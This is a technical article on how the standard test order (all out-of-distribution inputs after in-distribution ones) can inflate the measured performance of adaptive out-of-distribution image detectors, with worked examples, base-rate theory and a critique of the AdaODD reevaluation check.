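# Label leakage in tests of adaptive out-of-distribution detectors, and reevaluation on in-distribution data as a check

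## How out-of-distribution detectors are tested, and what changes when they adapt

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An ordinary image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. If it receives a picture from SVHN, a collection of street-view house numbers, it will still assign a label such as "truck" or "bird", often with high confidence. An OOD detector adds a check on whether the classifier should label the input at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives medical diagnosis and driving as examples: a diagnostic system without such a check will misjudge a disease that was not in its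 training data, and a self-driving car should hand control to a person in an unknown scene.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Most benchmarks distinguish the two by class, which is partly a convention. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still one of the known classes. House numbers are clearly OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they differ from its training images in both content and style, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues put them in the easier "far-OOD" group. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) still included the pairing of CIFAR-10 with house numbers when they tested a new detector in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

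### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector gives each image x a score S(x), which is high for images that look ID. It accepts the image if S(x) is at least some threshold λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the largest probability it assigns to any class. Another common score uses feature vectors, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents images internally. This score is the negative of the distance from the new image's vector to its nearest neighbours among the training vectors. The tester sets λ using only ID images, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

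Two metrics summarise the result. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

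Suppose five CIFAR-10 images score 0.95, 0.92, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five house numbers score 0.75, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Accepting at least 95% of five ID images means accepting all of them, so the threshold λ is 0.40. Two house numbers, at 0.75 and 0.50, score above it, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one ID image and one house number, in which the ID image scores higher. The top three ID images score higher than all five house numbers, the one at 0.70 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. That makes 22 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88.

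AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists an AUROC of 0.91 for the plain confidence score, which sounds respectable, but its FPR95 is 59.66%, the share of SVHN's house numbers that it accepts as in-distribution. A nearest-neighbour score does better, with an AUROC of 0.96 and an FPR95 of 24.53%.

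The "false positive rate" counts different errors in different papers, depending on which class is treated as positive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their rate is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

### The standard test order

The usual test has two stages. The tester first runs the detector on the ID test images, records their scores and fixes λ. The tester then runs the detector on one OOD dataset, compares its scores with the recorded ID scores, and does the same for each remaining OOD dataset. OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark uses 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images as ID data and six OOD datasets: CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's, and four more distant ones, including SVHN.

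This order is convenient and harmless for a frozen detector, one that does not change during the test. If the detector scores each image on its own, S(x) depends only on x, so each image gets the same score even if the house-number images are shuffled, interleaved with CIFAR-10 images or run before the ID images. The proportion of OOD inputs does not matter to the metrics either. FPR95 is a share of the OOD inputs, at a threshold that depends only on the ID inputs, and AUROC compares one input of each kind. Doubling the number of house-number images therefore makes both estimates more precise without changing the quantities being estimated. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes formally that AUROC depends on the ID and OOD distributions but not on the share π of OOD inputs in the mixture. Plain accuracy does depend on this share, since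 a detector that flags everything is right 99% of the time on a stream that is 99% OOD.

So nobody working with frozen detectors had reason to consider the composition of the stream (the share π and the order in which ID and OOD inputs arrive).

### Why researchers made detectors adaptive

A frozen detector has to draw its boundary before it has met a single outlier. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, showed that without further assumptions this cannot work in general. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more ID training data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that its class of models allows, whatever the ID and OOD distributions turn out to be. The error in question is a weighted sum,

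error = (1 − π) × (error on ID inputs) + π × (error on OOD inputs),

and π is unknown.

A small example explains the negative result. A group of ambiguous images contains 20% of all ID inputs and 50% of all OOD inputs, and everything outside the group is easy to sort. If π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD, accepting the group gives an error of 0.5π, and flagging it gives an error of 0.2(1 − π). Accepting is better when π is 0.1 (0.05 against 0.18), but flagging is much better when π is 0.9 (0.02 against 0.45). An algorithm with only ID data has no information about π, so it must use the same policy in both cases, and more ID data will not help it choose. Fang and colleagues' theorem covers this case. It states that OOD detection is not learnable when the ID and OOD distributions overlap and the class of models can reach zero error on ID inputs taken alone and on OOD inputs taken alone.

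They also proved a negative result for distributions that do not overlap, under conditions on the model class's capacity, and their 2024 extension contains corresponding results for AUROC. AUROC does not depend on π, so an unknown π is not the only obstacle. The detector also has no information about where the outliers lie.

It is less clear how much this should worry practitioners. The same authors found conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where the images' classes and styles clearly differ from those of the training set. Detecting house numbers when the training set is CIFAR-10 seems to be such a case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where roughly one amount of data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform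 learnability, where the amount may vary with the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. The negative results are a better argument for adaptation when outliers resemble the training data than when they are house numbers, and they do not establish that adaptation will succeed.

Still, they identify what is missing, and a test stream can supply some of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with numbers in place of images. ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values cluster around 2 with standard deviation 1/2. A detector that knows only the ID values might flag everything above 1.96, which means accepting nearly half of the outliers. Once it has some idea where the outliers are, it can lower the cutoff to 1.35, which classifies 91% of ID values and 90% of OOD values correctly.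 The lower cutoff also wrongly flags a few per cent more of the ID values.

### Storing examples and updating weights

An adaptive detector updates itself using the unlabelled inputs it is tested on. Because it has no true labels, it relies on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions treated as correct. The detector state is everything in the detector that past inputs have changed, and the main designs differ in where they keep this state.

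Some detectors store examples instead of changing the classifier. They keep a memory bank of feature vectors and compare each new input with it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which the detector adds the most ID-looking inputs to an ID bank, or the most OOD-looking ones to an OOD dictionary, and scores later inputs against the enlarged store. AdaODD, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is a detector of this kind. Its FPR95 on SVHN is 2.17%, against 24.53% for the frozen nearest-neighbour detector. The same idea is used with vision-language models, which match images with words. *TINS* (2026) starts from a fixed bank of "negative" labels, words far from any ID class, and extends it with descriptions learned from test images that look OOD.

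Other detectors update the network's weights. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) computes the mean and spread of the confidence scores on ID training data and sets one margin above the mean and another below it. A test image that scores above the upper margin becomes a pseudo-ID example and replaces the stored image of its class in a small memory. An image that scores below the lower margin becomes a pseudo-OOD example, and the detector trains the network to move its prediction for that image towards equal probability for every class. Yang, Liang and colleagues warn that training on pseudo-OOD images alone makes the network forget its original task, so each update also includes the stored ID images, one per class, and a penalty for departing from the original network's predictions.

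### What an all-OOD stream gives away

When an adaptive detector goes through the standard test, its ID scores and threshold are computed before it adapts. Every input after that is OOD, and the detector changes as it processes them. FPR95 and AUROC therefore compare ID scores from one detector state with OOD scores from a series of later states.

The toy scores from earlier show what can go wrong with a crude update rule that subtracts 0.1 from all later scores each time the detector flags an input. The threshold stays at 0.40, and the house numbers arrive with the most obvious outlier first.

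| Arrival | Frozen score | Subtracted so far | Adapted score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.10 | flag |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.10 | flag |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.10 | flag |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.20 | flag |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.35 | flag |

FPR95 falls from 40% to zero, and AUROC rises from 0.88 to 1, because the lowest recorded ID score, 0.40, now exceeds every OOD score. Yet the detector has learned nothing about house numbers. Its final state subtracts 0.5 from every score, so if it scored all ten images in that state, their ranking would be the same as before and AUROC would be 0.88 again. It would also accept only two of the five CIFAR-10 images. The result also depends on the order of the images. If the same house numbers arrive in reverse order, the detector accepts those at 0.75 and 0.50 before it has flagged anything, and FPR95 stays at 40%.

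This is label leakage, meaning that information about the true ID or OOD labels reaches the detector through the test itself, here through the composition of the stream. After the threshold is set, every input is OOD, which favours an adaptive detector in two ways. First, the detector can drift towards flagging more inputs as OOD without making errors, because there are no ID inputs to misclassify. Second, every "OOD" pseudo-label is correct, so whatever the detector stores or learns as an outlier is a true outlier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledged the concern that under their own protocol a model might simply label every input OOD, and they responded by running the ID data through the adapted detector again.

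A designer could exploit the schedule on purpose. The simplest rule would flag everything after the threshold phase, for an FPR95 of zero. A subtler one would estimate π from recent verdicts and become stricter as the estimate rose. This is not obviously cheating, since Balachandran models outliers as arriving in bursts because, he argues, they do so in production. In the example of the ambiguous images, knowing that π was 0.9 would have been a sound reason to flag them. On an all-OOD stream, however, the estimate climbs towards 1 and the rule eventually flags nearly everything. The estimate is correct for that stream, but the resulting FPR95 doesn't measure how well the rule distinguishes a truck from a house number.

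More often the benefit would be unintended. Nothing in the update rules of AUTO or *TINS* refers to the order of a test, but both papers describe effects that can lower scores for ID and OOD samples alike. Yang, Liang and colleagues observe that the confidence scores of all samples fall as the network trains on outliers, and they adjust their lower margin to allow for it. *TINS* builds on an approach that puts stored negatives in the denominator of the score, so a growing bank can lower the scores of ID images too, and its method is designed to control this effect. Such a general drop in scores is a defect in ordinary use, but on an all-OOD stream it would look like improved detection. Checking the code for a rule that exploits the test order would not reveal the problem.

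This does not mean that every gain from adaptation is spurious. Yang, Liang and colleagues tested AUTO on CIFAR-10 with streams that were half ID, where flagging everything would not have helped. They report an average FPR95 of 6.47% over six OOD datasets, against 46.49% for the same network's frozen confidence score. A detector that had learned what house numbers look like would also improve on a stream made up entirely of them, and its FPR95 could match that of a detector that had merely drifted. The two would differ on later ID images, such as a photograph of a truck, but the standard order has no ID images after the OOD stream.

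## Theory: what a detector gains when every input is anomalous

The toy detector in the last section started from a real confidence score and gradually lowered it. A cruder detector ignores its input and returns minus the number of inputs it has seen so far, so the first image scores −1, the second −2, and so on.

Suppose a detector scores each input as minus the number of inputs it has received so far, and it receives 1,000 CIFAR-10 images followed by 1,000 images of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images score from −1 to −1,000, and a threshold of −950 accepts 95% of them. The house numbers score from −1,001 to −2,000. Every ID image scores higher than every OOD image, so AUROC is 1 and FPR95 is 0. If the same 2,000 images are shuffled, AUROC drops to about 0.5 (varying by roughly 0.013 between shuffles) and FPR95 rises to about 95%. With the house numbers first, AUROC is 0. If the tester runs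 the CIFAR-10 images again after the original test, they score from −2,001 to −3,000, and the detector accepts none of them.

As with the toy detector, the ID and OOD scores come from different detector states, so AUROC here measures only the order in which the images arrived. With the counter fixed at any one value, all 2,000 images get the same score, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Real detectors drift less than this, but a moderate drift is enough to matter. Write the score at time t as

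S_t(x) = g(x) + c_t,

where g depends on the input and c depends only on what came before. Suppose that g follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 1, for both groups, so that there is nothing to detect. If c falls by d between the ID phase and the OOD phase, the measured AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. A fall of 1 gives 0.76 and a fall of 2 gives 0.92. FPR95 improves from 95% to 74% and 36%.

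Statisticians know this problem from cross-validation, where they train several models on different parts of a small dataset and test each on the part left out. Some then pool the scores from all the models into one AUROC. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) splits a prediction into the same two components and describes an extreme case. A model ignores its input and returns 1/p − 1/n, where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative cases in its training data. With 15 cases of each kind, leaving out a positive one gives 1/14 − 1/15, or about +0.005, and leaving out a negative one gives about −0.005. Every positive case therefore scores higher than every negative one, and the pooled AUROC is 1.

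The bias can also run the other way. Leaving out a positive case makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, and most classifiers give lower scores when positives are rarer. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found pooled AUROCs below 0.3 on random data. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) tests classifiers of eye movements with shuffled labels. It reports an average AUROC of 0.41 for one task when the folds (the parts left out in turn) had unequal class proportions. AUROCs computed within balanced folds averaged 0.49 to 0.51 wherever the shuffling removed the signal. Montoya Perez and colleagues avoid the bias by leaving out one positive and one negative case at a time and scoring both with the same model. The equivalent for an adaptive detector is to compare ID and OOD inputs scored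 in the same state.

Other test inputs can affect a score even when the detector has no lasting memory. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) used models that estimate how probable an image is. Batch normalisation rescales an image's internal features, using either fixed averages from training or the averages of the image's batch. With fixed averages, one model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.48 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images and only 2.44 for house numbers, so it assigned the house numbers higher probability. With batch averages, the figures were 3.51 and 11.10. A detector based on this increase raised AUROC from 0.07 to 1.00.

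But Song and colleagues scored house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images in separate batches, so the make-up of each batch revealed the label. They also mixed in training images and found that the method still worked when test images were only 15% of the batch. This suggests that a few outliers are enough to shift the averages. It doesn't show whether the score of a CIFAR-10 image in the same batch would jump as well, since the same averages would rescale it.

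### Base rates

A detector can also gain from an all-OOD stream by adjusting its threshold to the share of outliers. The Gaussian example from Zhang and colleagues, with ID values around 0 (standard deviation 1) and OOD values around 2 (standard deviation 1/2), is simple enough to work out in full. Assume that the detector knows both distributions exactly. Its score is −x, so it flags every value above some cutoff t, and its total error, weighted by π as before, is

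error(t) = (1 − π) × P(ID value > t) + π × P(OOD value < t).

Raising t a little saves some ID errors and adds some OOD errors. At the minimum the two effects balance, which means that (1 − π) times the ID density at t equals π times the OOD density at t. Inserting the two normal densities and taking logarithms gives

1.5t² − 8t + 8 + ln[(1 − π)/(2π)] = 0,

and the smaller root is the best cutoff:

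t = (8 − √(16 − 6 ln[(1 − π)/(2π)])) / 3.

| OOD share π | Best cutoff | ID wrongly flagged | OOD wrongly accepted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none: flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 3.7% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 12% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 23% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 36% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

At π = 0.01 the expression under the root is negative, so the equation has no solution. Outliers are then so rare that, at any cutoff, the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching outliers. This holds for π up to about 0.037. The best cutoff keeps falling as π approaches 1, and on a stream with no ID inputs the best rule is to flag everything.

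The detector has the same information about the outliers in the last row as in the first, and AUROC is 0.96 throughout. More generally, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio, the density of OOD inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs at x, and that weighing the two kinds of error differently changes only the threshold. The threshold that minimizes total error is (1 − π)/π, the ratio of the ID base rate to the OOD base rate, which is 9 when π is 0.1 and 1/9 when π is 0.9.

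After such a change, the reported FPR95 is no longer measured at a cutoff that accepts 95% of ID values. The cutoff that does is 1.645, and it also accepts 24% of the outliers. If the tester sets this cutoff during the ID phase and the detector then lowers it to 0.36, the reported FPR95 falls to 0.05%. The detector now accepts only 64% of ID values, but the test can't detect this because no ID values remain in the stream.

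A rule that estimates π from its own recent verdicts, like the one in the last section, soon ends up there. Suppose its cutoff starts at 1.645 and, after each block of inputs, it sets its estimate of π to the share it just flagged. In an all-OOD stream, it flags 76% of the first block, which lowers the cutoff to 0.93. It then flags 98% of the second block, and the cutoff falls to 0.44, then 0.03, then −0.33, where it would flag 63% of ID values. If half the stream is ID, the cutoff settles near 1.13 and the rule flags about 13% of ID values.

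AUROC is immune to a change of threshold, but not if the estimate of π enters the score. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, write the probability that an input is OOD as

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/(π × LR)),

where LR is the likelihood ratio. Consider inputs for which LR is always 1, so that they contain no evidence either way, and let the detector score each input by its probability of being ID. The score is then simply 1 − π. If the detector's estimate of π is 0.1 during the ID phase and 0.9 during the OOD phase, every ID input scores 0.9, every OOD input scores 0.1, and AUROC is 1. The base rate has become a drifting constant like the counter's.

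The cutoffs that Zhang and colleagues give are much less extreme. Their cutoff moves from 1.96, which would be best at a π of about 7%, to 1.35, which would be best at about 32%. They report a loss in ID accuracy of 4 percentage points, but this figure mixes two conventions. The 95% they give for 1.96 is two-sided, since 95% of ID values lie between −1.96 and 1.96, while 97.5% lie below 1.96. The 91% they give for 1.35 is one-sided, and only 82% of ID values lie between −1.35 and 1.35. With one-sided figures for both cutoffs, accuracy falls from 97.5% to 91.1%, a loss of 6.4 points.

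Few-shot learning, in which a system must recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples, shows how much accuracy methods can lose when the base rates they were tuned to change. Some few-shot methods classify a whole set of unlabelled images together, and the standard tests give them exactly equal numbers from each class. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) showed that leading methods had this balance built in. One forced its answers to divide equally among the classes, and another penalised unequal divisions. This was not obviously cheating, since the classes in the tests were in fact equal. When Veilleux and colleagues drew the class proportions at random, the first method lost between 18% and 20% in accuracy on every benchmark in the five-class tests, and the second lost up to 20%. Some methods that classify images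 together fell below systems that classify one image at a time, which the change could not affect.

### Pseudo-labels that cannot be wrong

For detectors that store or train on the inputs they have flagged, the stream also determines how many of those inputs really are OOD. If a detector flags a share T of OOD inputs and a share F of ID inputs, the share of its "OOD" pseudo-labels that are correct is

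πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

When π is 1 this equals 1, even for a detector that would flag half of all ID inputs.

In the Gaussian example with the cutoff at 1.645, T is 76% and F is 5%. Among 10,000 inputs at π = 0.01, the detector flags 76 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs.

| OOD share π | "OOD" pseudo-labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
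| 0.05 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 13% |

The update rule therefore works almost as well on an even mixture as on an all-OOD stream. Problems arise when outliers are rare, as they usually are in monitoring. Stored mistakes can then make further mistakes more likely, as Balachandran's model of memory banks describes.

The natural defence is to store only the most extreme inputs, which works better the less the two distributions overlap. In the example, the likelihood ratio peaks at 28.8 for a value near 2.67. By Zhang and Wischik's formula, even that value has only a 23% chance of being an outlier when π is 0.01, so even the strictest margin cannot produce a mostly correct store. Zhang and colleagues also consider an easy case with the outliers centred on 10 instead of 2. A cutoff of 5 would then catch practically all the outliers and only about three in every ten million ID values, so almost all the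 pseudo-labels would be correct even at π = 0.01. For a good CIFAR-10 network, house numbers are probably closer to the easy case and images of unfamiliar animals closer to the hard one.

An all-OOD stream favours only some kinds of update. If a detector also stores inputs that it takes to be ID, each of those pseudo-labels is wrong, because the stream contains no ID inputs. At the 1.645 cutoff, the detector in the example would accept 24% of the outliers as ID. Storing only inputs with values below 1 would reduce the share stored as ID to 2%. Detectors that learn mainly from supposed outliers can therefore gain more from the standard test than those that learn mainly from supposed ID inputs.

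In the simulation behind their Gaussian figure, Zhang and colleagues put known OOD values into the detector's memory before the test began. Just a few of these values sharply reduced the false positive rate. The simulation illustrates the benefit of correct labels, but it does not test whether a detector can label inputs correctly on its own.

They also tried a score based on the log of the likelihood ratio, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Given true OOD images, amounting to 10% of the test set, the method reached an average AUROC of 99.8% over four datasets. When it collected low-confidence test images instead, AUROC fell to 1.8%. They attribute the drop to an empty store at the start and mislabelled images later on. Neither explanation seems sufficient, because random mistakes would pull AUROC towards 50%. At 1.8%, the score ranked nearly every pair of ID and OOD images backwards, which points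 to a systematic effect. One possibility is that scores rise as the store fills, a drift that can lower AUROC as well as raise it.

### Learning about the outliers

Some of what a detector learns from a stream would be just as useful on a stream with a different composition. The Gaussian example includes both this kind of learning and the kind that depends on the stream's composition. ID values alone don't show which side the outliers are on, so a detector that has seen only ID values might flag values above 1.96 or below −1.96. It then wrongly flags 5% of ID values and misses 47% of the outliers. Once it has learned that the outliers lie to the right, it can flag only values above 1.645, which still wrongly flags 5% of ID values but misses only 24% of the outliers. AUROC rises from 0.93 to 0.96. A test of adaptation should reward these gains, which hold for every π and every order of arrival.

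Lowering the cutoff further, from 1.645 to 1.35, reduces the misses to 10% but raises the false alarms from 5% to 9%, and leaves AUROC unchanged. Whether this is an improvement depends on the stream, since total error falls from 14.4% to 9.3% at π = 0.5 but rises from 6.9% to 8.9% at π = 0.1. On an all-OOD stream, this and any further reduction would look like an improvement because there are no in-distribution inputs to cause false alarms.

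The useful kind of learning doesn't require a stream of pure outliers. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, proved that unlabelled data can yield detectors that are optimal whatever the distribution of the novelties. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, developed the approach for an unlabelled sample that may contain both kinds of input. The central idea is to compare the density of the mixed sample with that of known ID data. Their ratio at any point is

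(1 − π) + π × LR,

which rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises. Ranking inputs by one is the same as ranking them by the other, so a detector can learn the best possible ranking without ever finding out what π is.

The detector needs far more data when outliers are rare. In the Gaussian example, a stream with 1% outliers (π = 0.01) is at most 28% denser than the ID data at any point, whereas an all-OOD stream is up to 28.8 times as dense. The standard test therefore makes learning easier even for a detector that learns only legitimate information, because no ID data dilutes the outliers.

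Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) show in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* that a detector can learn from the data which directions separate outliers from typical inputs and still control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are actually ID. This share grows as π falls in the table above. The guarantee for their method, AdaDetect, requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the ID inputs in the test are interchangeable with the ID examples held for reference.

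If ID data can change over time, this assumption fails, and Balachandran proves that no method without labels can fully compensate. He compares a situation in which the ID data have drifted, making the most unusual ID inputs more common, with one in which the ID data are unchanged but outliers identical to those inputs have arrived. The unlabelled streams are the same in both situations, so a detector must treat them alike. A detector that flags at most 10% of ID inputs in the first situation can catch at most 69% of the outliers in the second when they make up 5% of the stream. This limit falls to 10% as their share approaches 100%. A benchmark that pairs unchanged ID data with an all-OOD stream contains only the second situation, so it doesn't penalize a detector for always attributing unusual inputs to outliers.

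## The first reevaluation experiment: AdaODD

After an all-OOD stream ends, the tester can run the ID images through the adapted detector again and measure the share it still accepts. Zhang and colleagues introduced this check in November 2023 to look for label leakage in their detector AdaODD, and they call this share the ID reevaluation accuracy.

The procedure predates AdaODD. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), researchers adapted classifiers to ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, then measured their accuracy on the clean originals to see how much they had forgotten. When Tent, an earlier adaptation method, went through one type of corruption after another without a reset, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images dropped rapidly after three types, eventually to 0%. *AdaNPC* (2023), which shares six authors with the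 AdaODD paper, describes a similar re-test of adapted classifiers on their original training domain.

These experiments measured classification accuracy, which can't reveal label leakage. A detector that subtracts a constant from every score may flag every photograph of a truck and still classify all of them as trucks. The same goes for the ID accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for AUTO on CIFAR-10, 94.98% against 94.87% before adaptation, since it counts images whether or not the detector would accept them. (AUTO appeared eight months before AdaODD, which Zhang and colleagues believed was the first OOD detector to learn from test inputs.)

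### How AdaODD scores and stores images

AdaODD's memory bank starts with the feature vectors of all the training images, scaled to length 1. Each stored vector zᵢ has a weight sᵢ, which is 1 for training images. For a new image x with feature vector z, the detector finds the k nearest stored vectors and averages their weighted distances:

S(x) = −(1/k) × Σ sᵢ‖z − zᵢ‖.

The tester sets λ on ID validation images as usual and keeps it fixed during adaptation. Zhang and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

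After classifying an image, the detector may store it, depending on its score S(x), the threshold λ and a margin γ ≥ 1. It stores the image as OOD, with a weight κ > 1, if S(x) < γλ, and as ID, with weight 1, if S(x) > λ/γ. Scores are negative, so a larger γ makes both conditions stricter. For example, if λ is −1 and γ is 1.5, the detector stores images that score below −1.5 as OOD and those above −0.67 as ID, and discards the rest. With γ = 1 it stores practically everything, and with γ = ∞ it stores nothing.

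A small example from the paper shows why κ must exceed 1. Let k = 1 and λ = −1, and let the bank contain two ID points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). An outlier at (2, 2) is 1.41 from its nearest neighbour, so it scores −1.41 and the detector flags it. Suppose the bank also contains an earlier outlier at (2.5, 2.5), which is only 0.71 from the new one. With a weight of 1, the new outlier would score −0.71 and the detector would accept it. Storing a true outlier would make detection worse, because outliers resemble each other. With weight κ, the score is −0.71κ, so κ must exceed 1.41 for the detector to flag the new outlier. The value used for CIFAR-10, κ = 5, gives −3.54.

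The weight only partly solves the problem. In this example, even with κ = 5, an outlier within 0.2 of the stored one would score above −1, and an exact copy would score 0, the highest possible. Averaging over 50 neighbours makes such high scores for outliers less likely.

The weight can also cause the detector to flag ID images. An ID image at (1.5, 1.5) lies 0.71 from (1, 1), so the detector accepts it. If an outlier then arrives at (1.75, 1.75), it scores −1.06, and with γ = 1 the detector stores it. The outlier is now the ID image's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0.35. Multiplying that distance by five gives a score of −1.77, so the detector now flags the ID image. With γ = 1.5, the detector would not have stored the outlier, because −1.06 is not below −1.5.

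So AdaODD changes an image's score only if newly stored examples join its k nearest neighbours, whereas the toy detector lowered all scores alike. Reevaluation shows how many ID images have crossed the threshold because stored outliers now lie near them.

Zhang and colleagues also give κ a statistical interpretation. They assume that the likelihood of an ID image decreases exponentially with its distance from a reference example, and that it decreases faster for doubtful test images than for training images used as references. Taking logarithms turns the two decay rates into weights on distance, and κ is their ratio. This does not determine κ's value, which they chose by trying 100 and the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

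### Two concerns and one measurement

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for running the ID images again. ID images may become harder to recognise as the bank fills with heavily weighted outliers, which would be a drawback of adaptation. Labels may also leak, since the detector could flag every new image as OOD, and this would undermine the test itself. Either problem would reduce the number of ID images that the detector accepts.

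For CIFAR-10, they adapted the detector on SVHN's house numbers and then scored the ID images against the enlarged bank. They report that adaptation reduced ID accuracy only slightly and conclude that "label leakage does not appear to be a significant concern in our setting". They do not say whether the detector kept storing images during this second pass. If it did, ID images that it accepted early could have raised the scores of later ones.

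SVHN is also an easy test, since few photographs of trucks or birds are likely to have house numbers among their nearest neighbours. CIFAR-100 is harder because it is closer to CIFAR-10. With a network trained to produce better-separated features, AdaODD's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 34.73%, against 38.83% for the frozen nearest-neighbour detector. The paper gives no reevaluation for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. With the same network, the frozen detector's FPR95 on SVHN was already only 2.42%, and AdaODD lowered it to 1.79%.

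The SVHN experiment also compared different values of κ and γ. A larger κ always reduced FPR95, but it also reduced ID reevaluation accuracy. FPR95 was worst when γ was either very small or very large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem at small γ to stored images that may not be outliers. That can't be right for a stream of house numbers, because every image in it is an outlier. The rule for storing ID examples is a likelier cause, because a small γ also lets more accepted house numbers into the bank with weight 1, where they raise the scores of other house numbers, as (2.5, 2.5) did in the example.

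They then chose values that kept ID accuracy close to the unadapted detector's. Reevaluation therefore helped select the settings it was meant to check, which makes the good result on CIFAR-10 less surprising.

Two errors in the paper may confuse readers. The text swaps the chosen values, giving κ = 1.5 and γ = 5.0. The list of settings has γ = 1.5 and κ = 5.0, and the search did not include a γ above 2 or a κ of 1.5. The discussion of SVHN puts the unadapted detector's FPR95 at 30.28%, while the results table has 24.53%. Neither error affects the main comparison, since AdaODD's FPR95 is far below both figures.

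### The trade-off on ImageNet

The fullest reevaluation figures are for ImageNet, with κ = 10 and four OOD datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. Zhang and colleagues varied the margin γ and report these averages:

| Margin γ | ID reevaluation accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93.10% | 15.97% |
| 1.1 | 94.40% | 30.16% |
| 1.2 | 94.65% | 37.81% |
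| ∞ (nothing stored) | 95.00% | 54.32% |

(The four ID accuracies at γ = 1.0 actually average 93.20%.) With γ = 1.0, the detector wrongly flags 69 of every 1,000 ID images instead of 50 and wrongly accepts 160 of every 1,000 outliers instead of 543.

A stricter cutoff alone could not have achieved this. If the frozen detector's ID and OOD scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, tightening its cutoff until it accepted 93.1% of ID images would reduce the share of accepted outliers from 54% to about 48%, still far above 16%.

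Going from γ = ∞ to γ = 1.1 reduces FPR95 by 24 points and lowers ID accuracy by only 0.6 points. Going on to γ = 1.0 reduces FPR95 by another 14 points but lowers ID accuracy by a further 1.3. The paper's headline result, a 38-point reduction from the frozen nearest-neighbour detector's 53.97%, uses γ = 1.0, the setting with the lowest ID accuracy in the table.

The loss of ID accuracy also varies between datasets. On iNaturalist, FPR95 falls from 59.08% to 4.48%, while ID accuracy drops by 1.5 points to 93.50%. On Places, FPR95 falls from 77.09% to 33.59%, and ID accuracy drops by 2.3 points to 92.70%. Perhaps more of the scenes in Places are close to ImageNet photographs, so their stored vectors are more often near ID images. ID accuracy on SUN is also 92.70%, so the paper's statement that ID accuracy stays above 93% even with κ = 10 holds for the average but not for every dataset.

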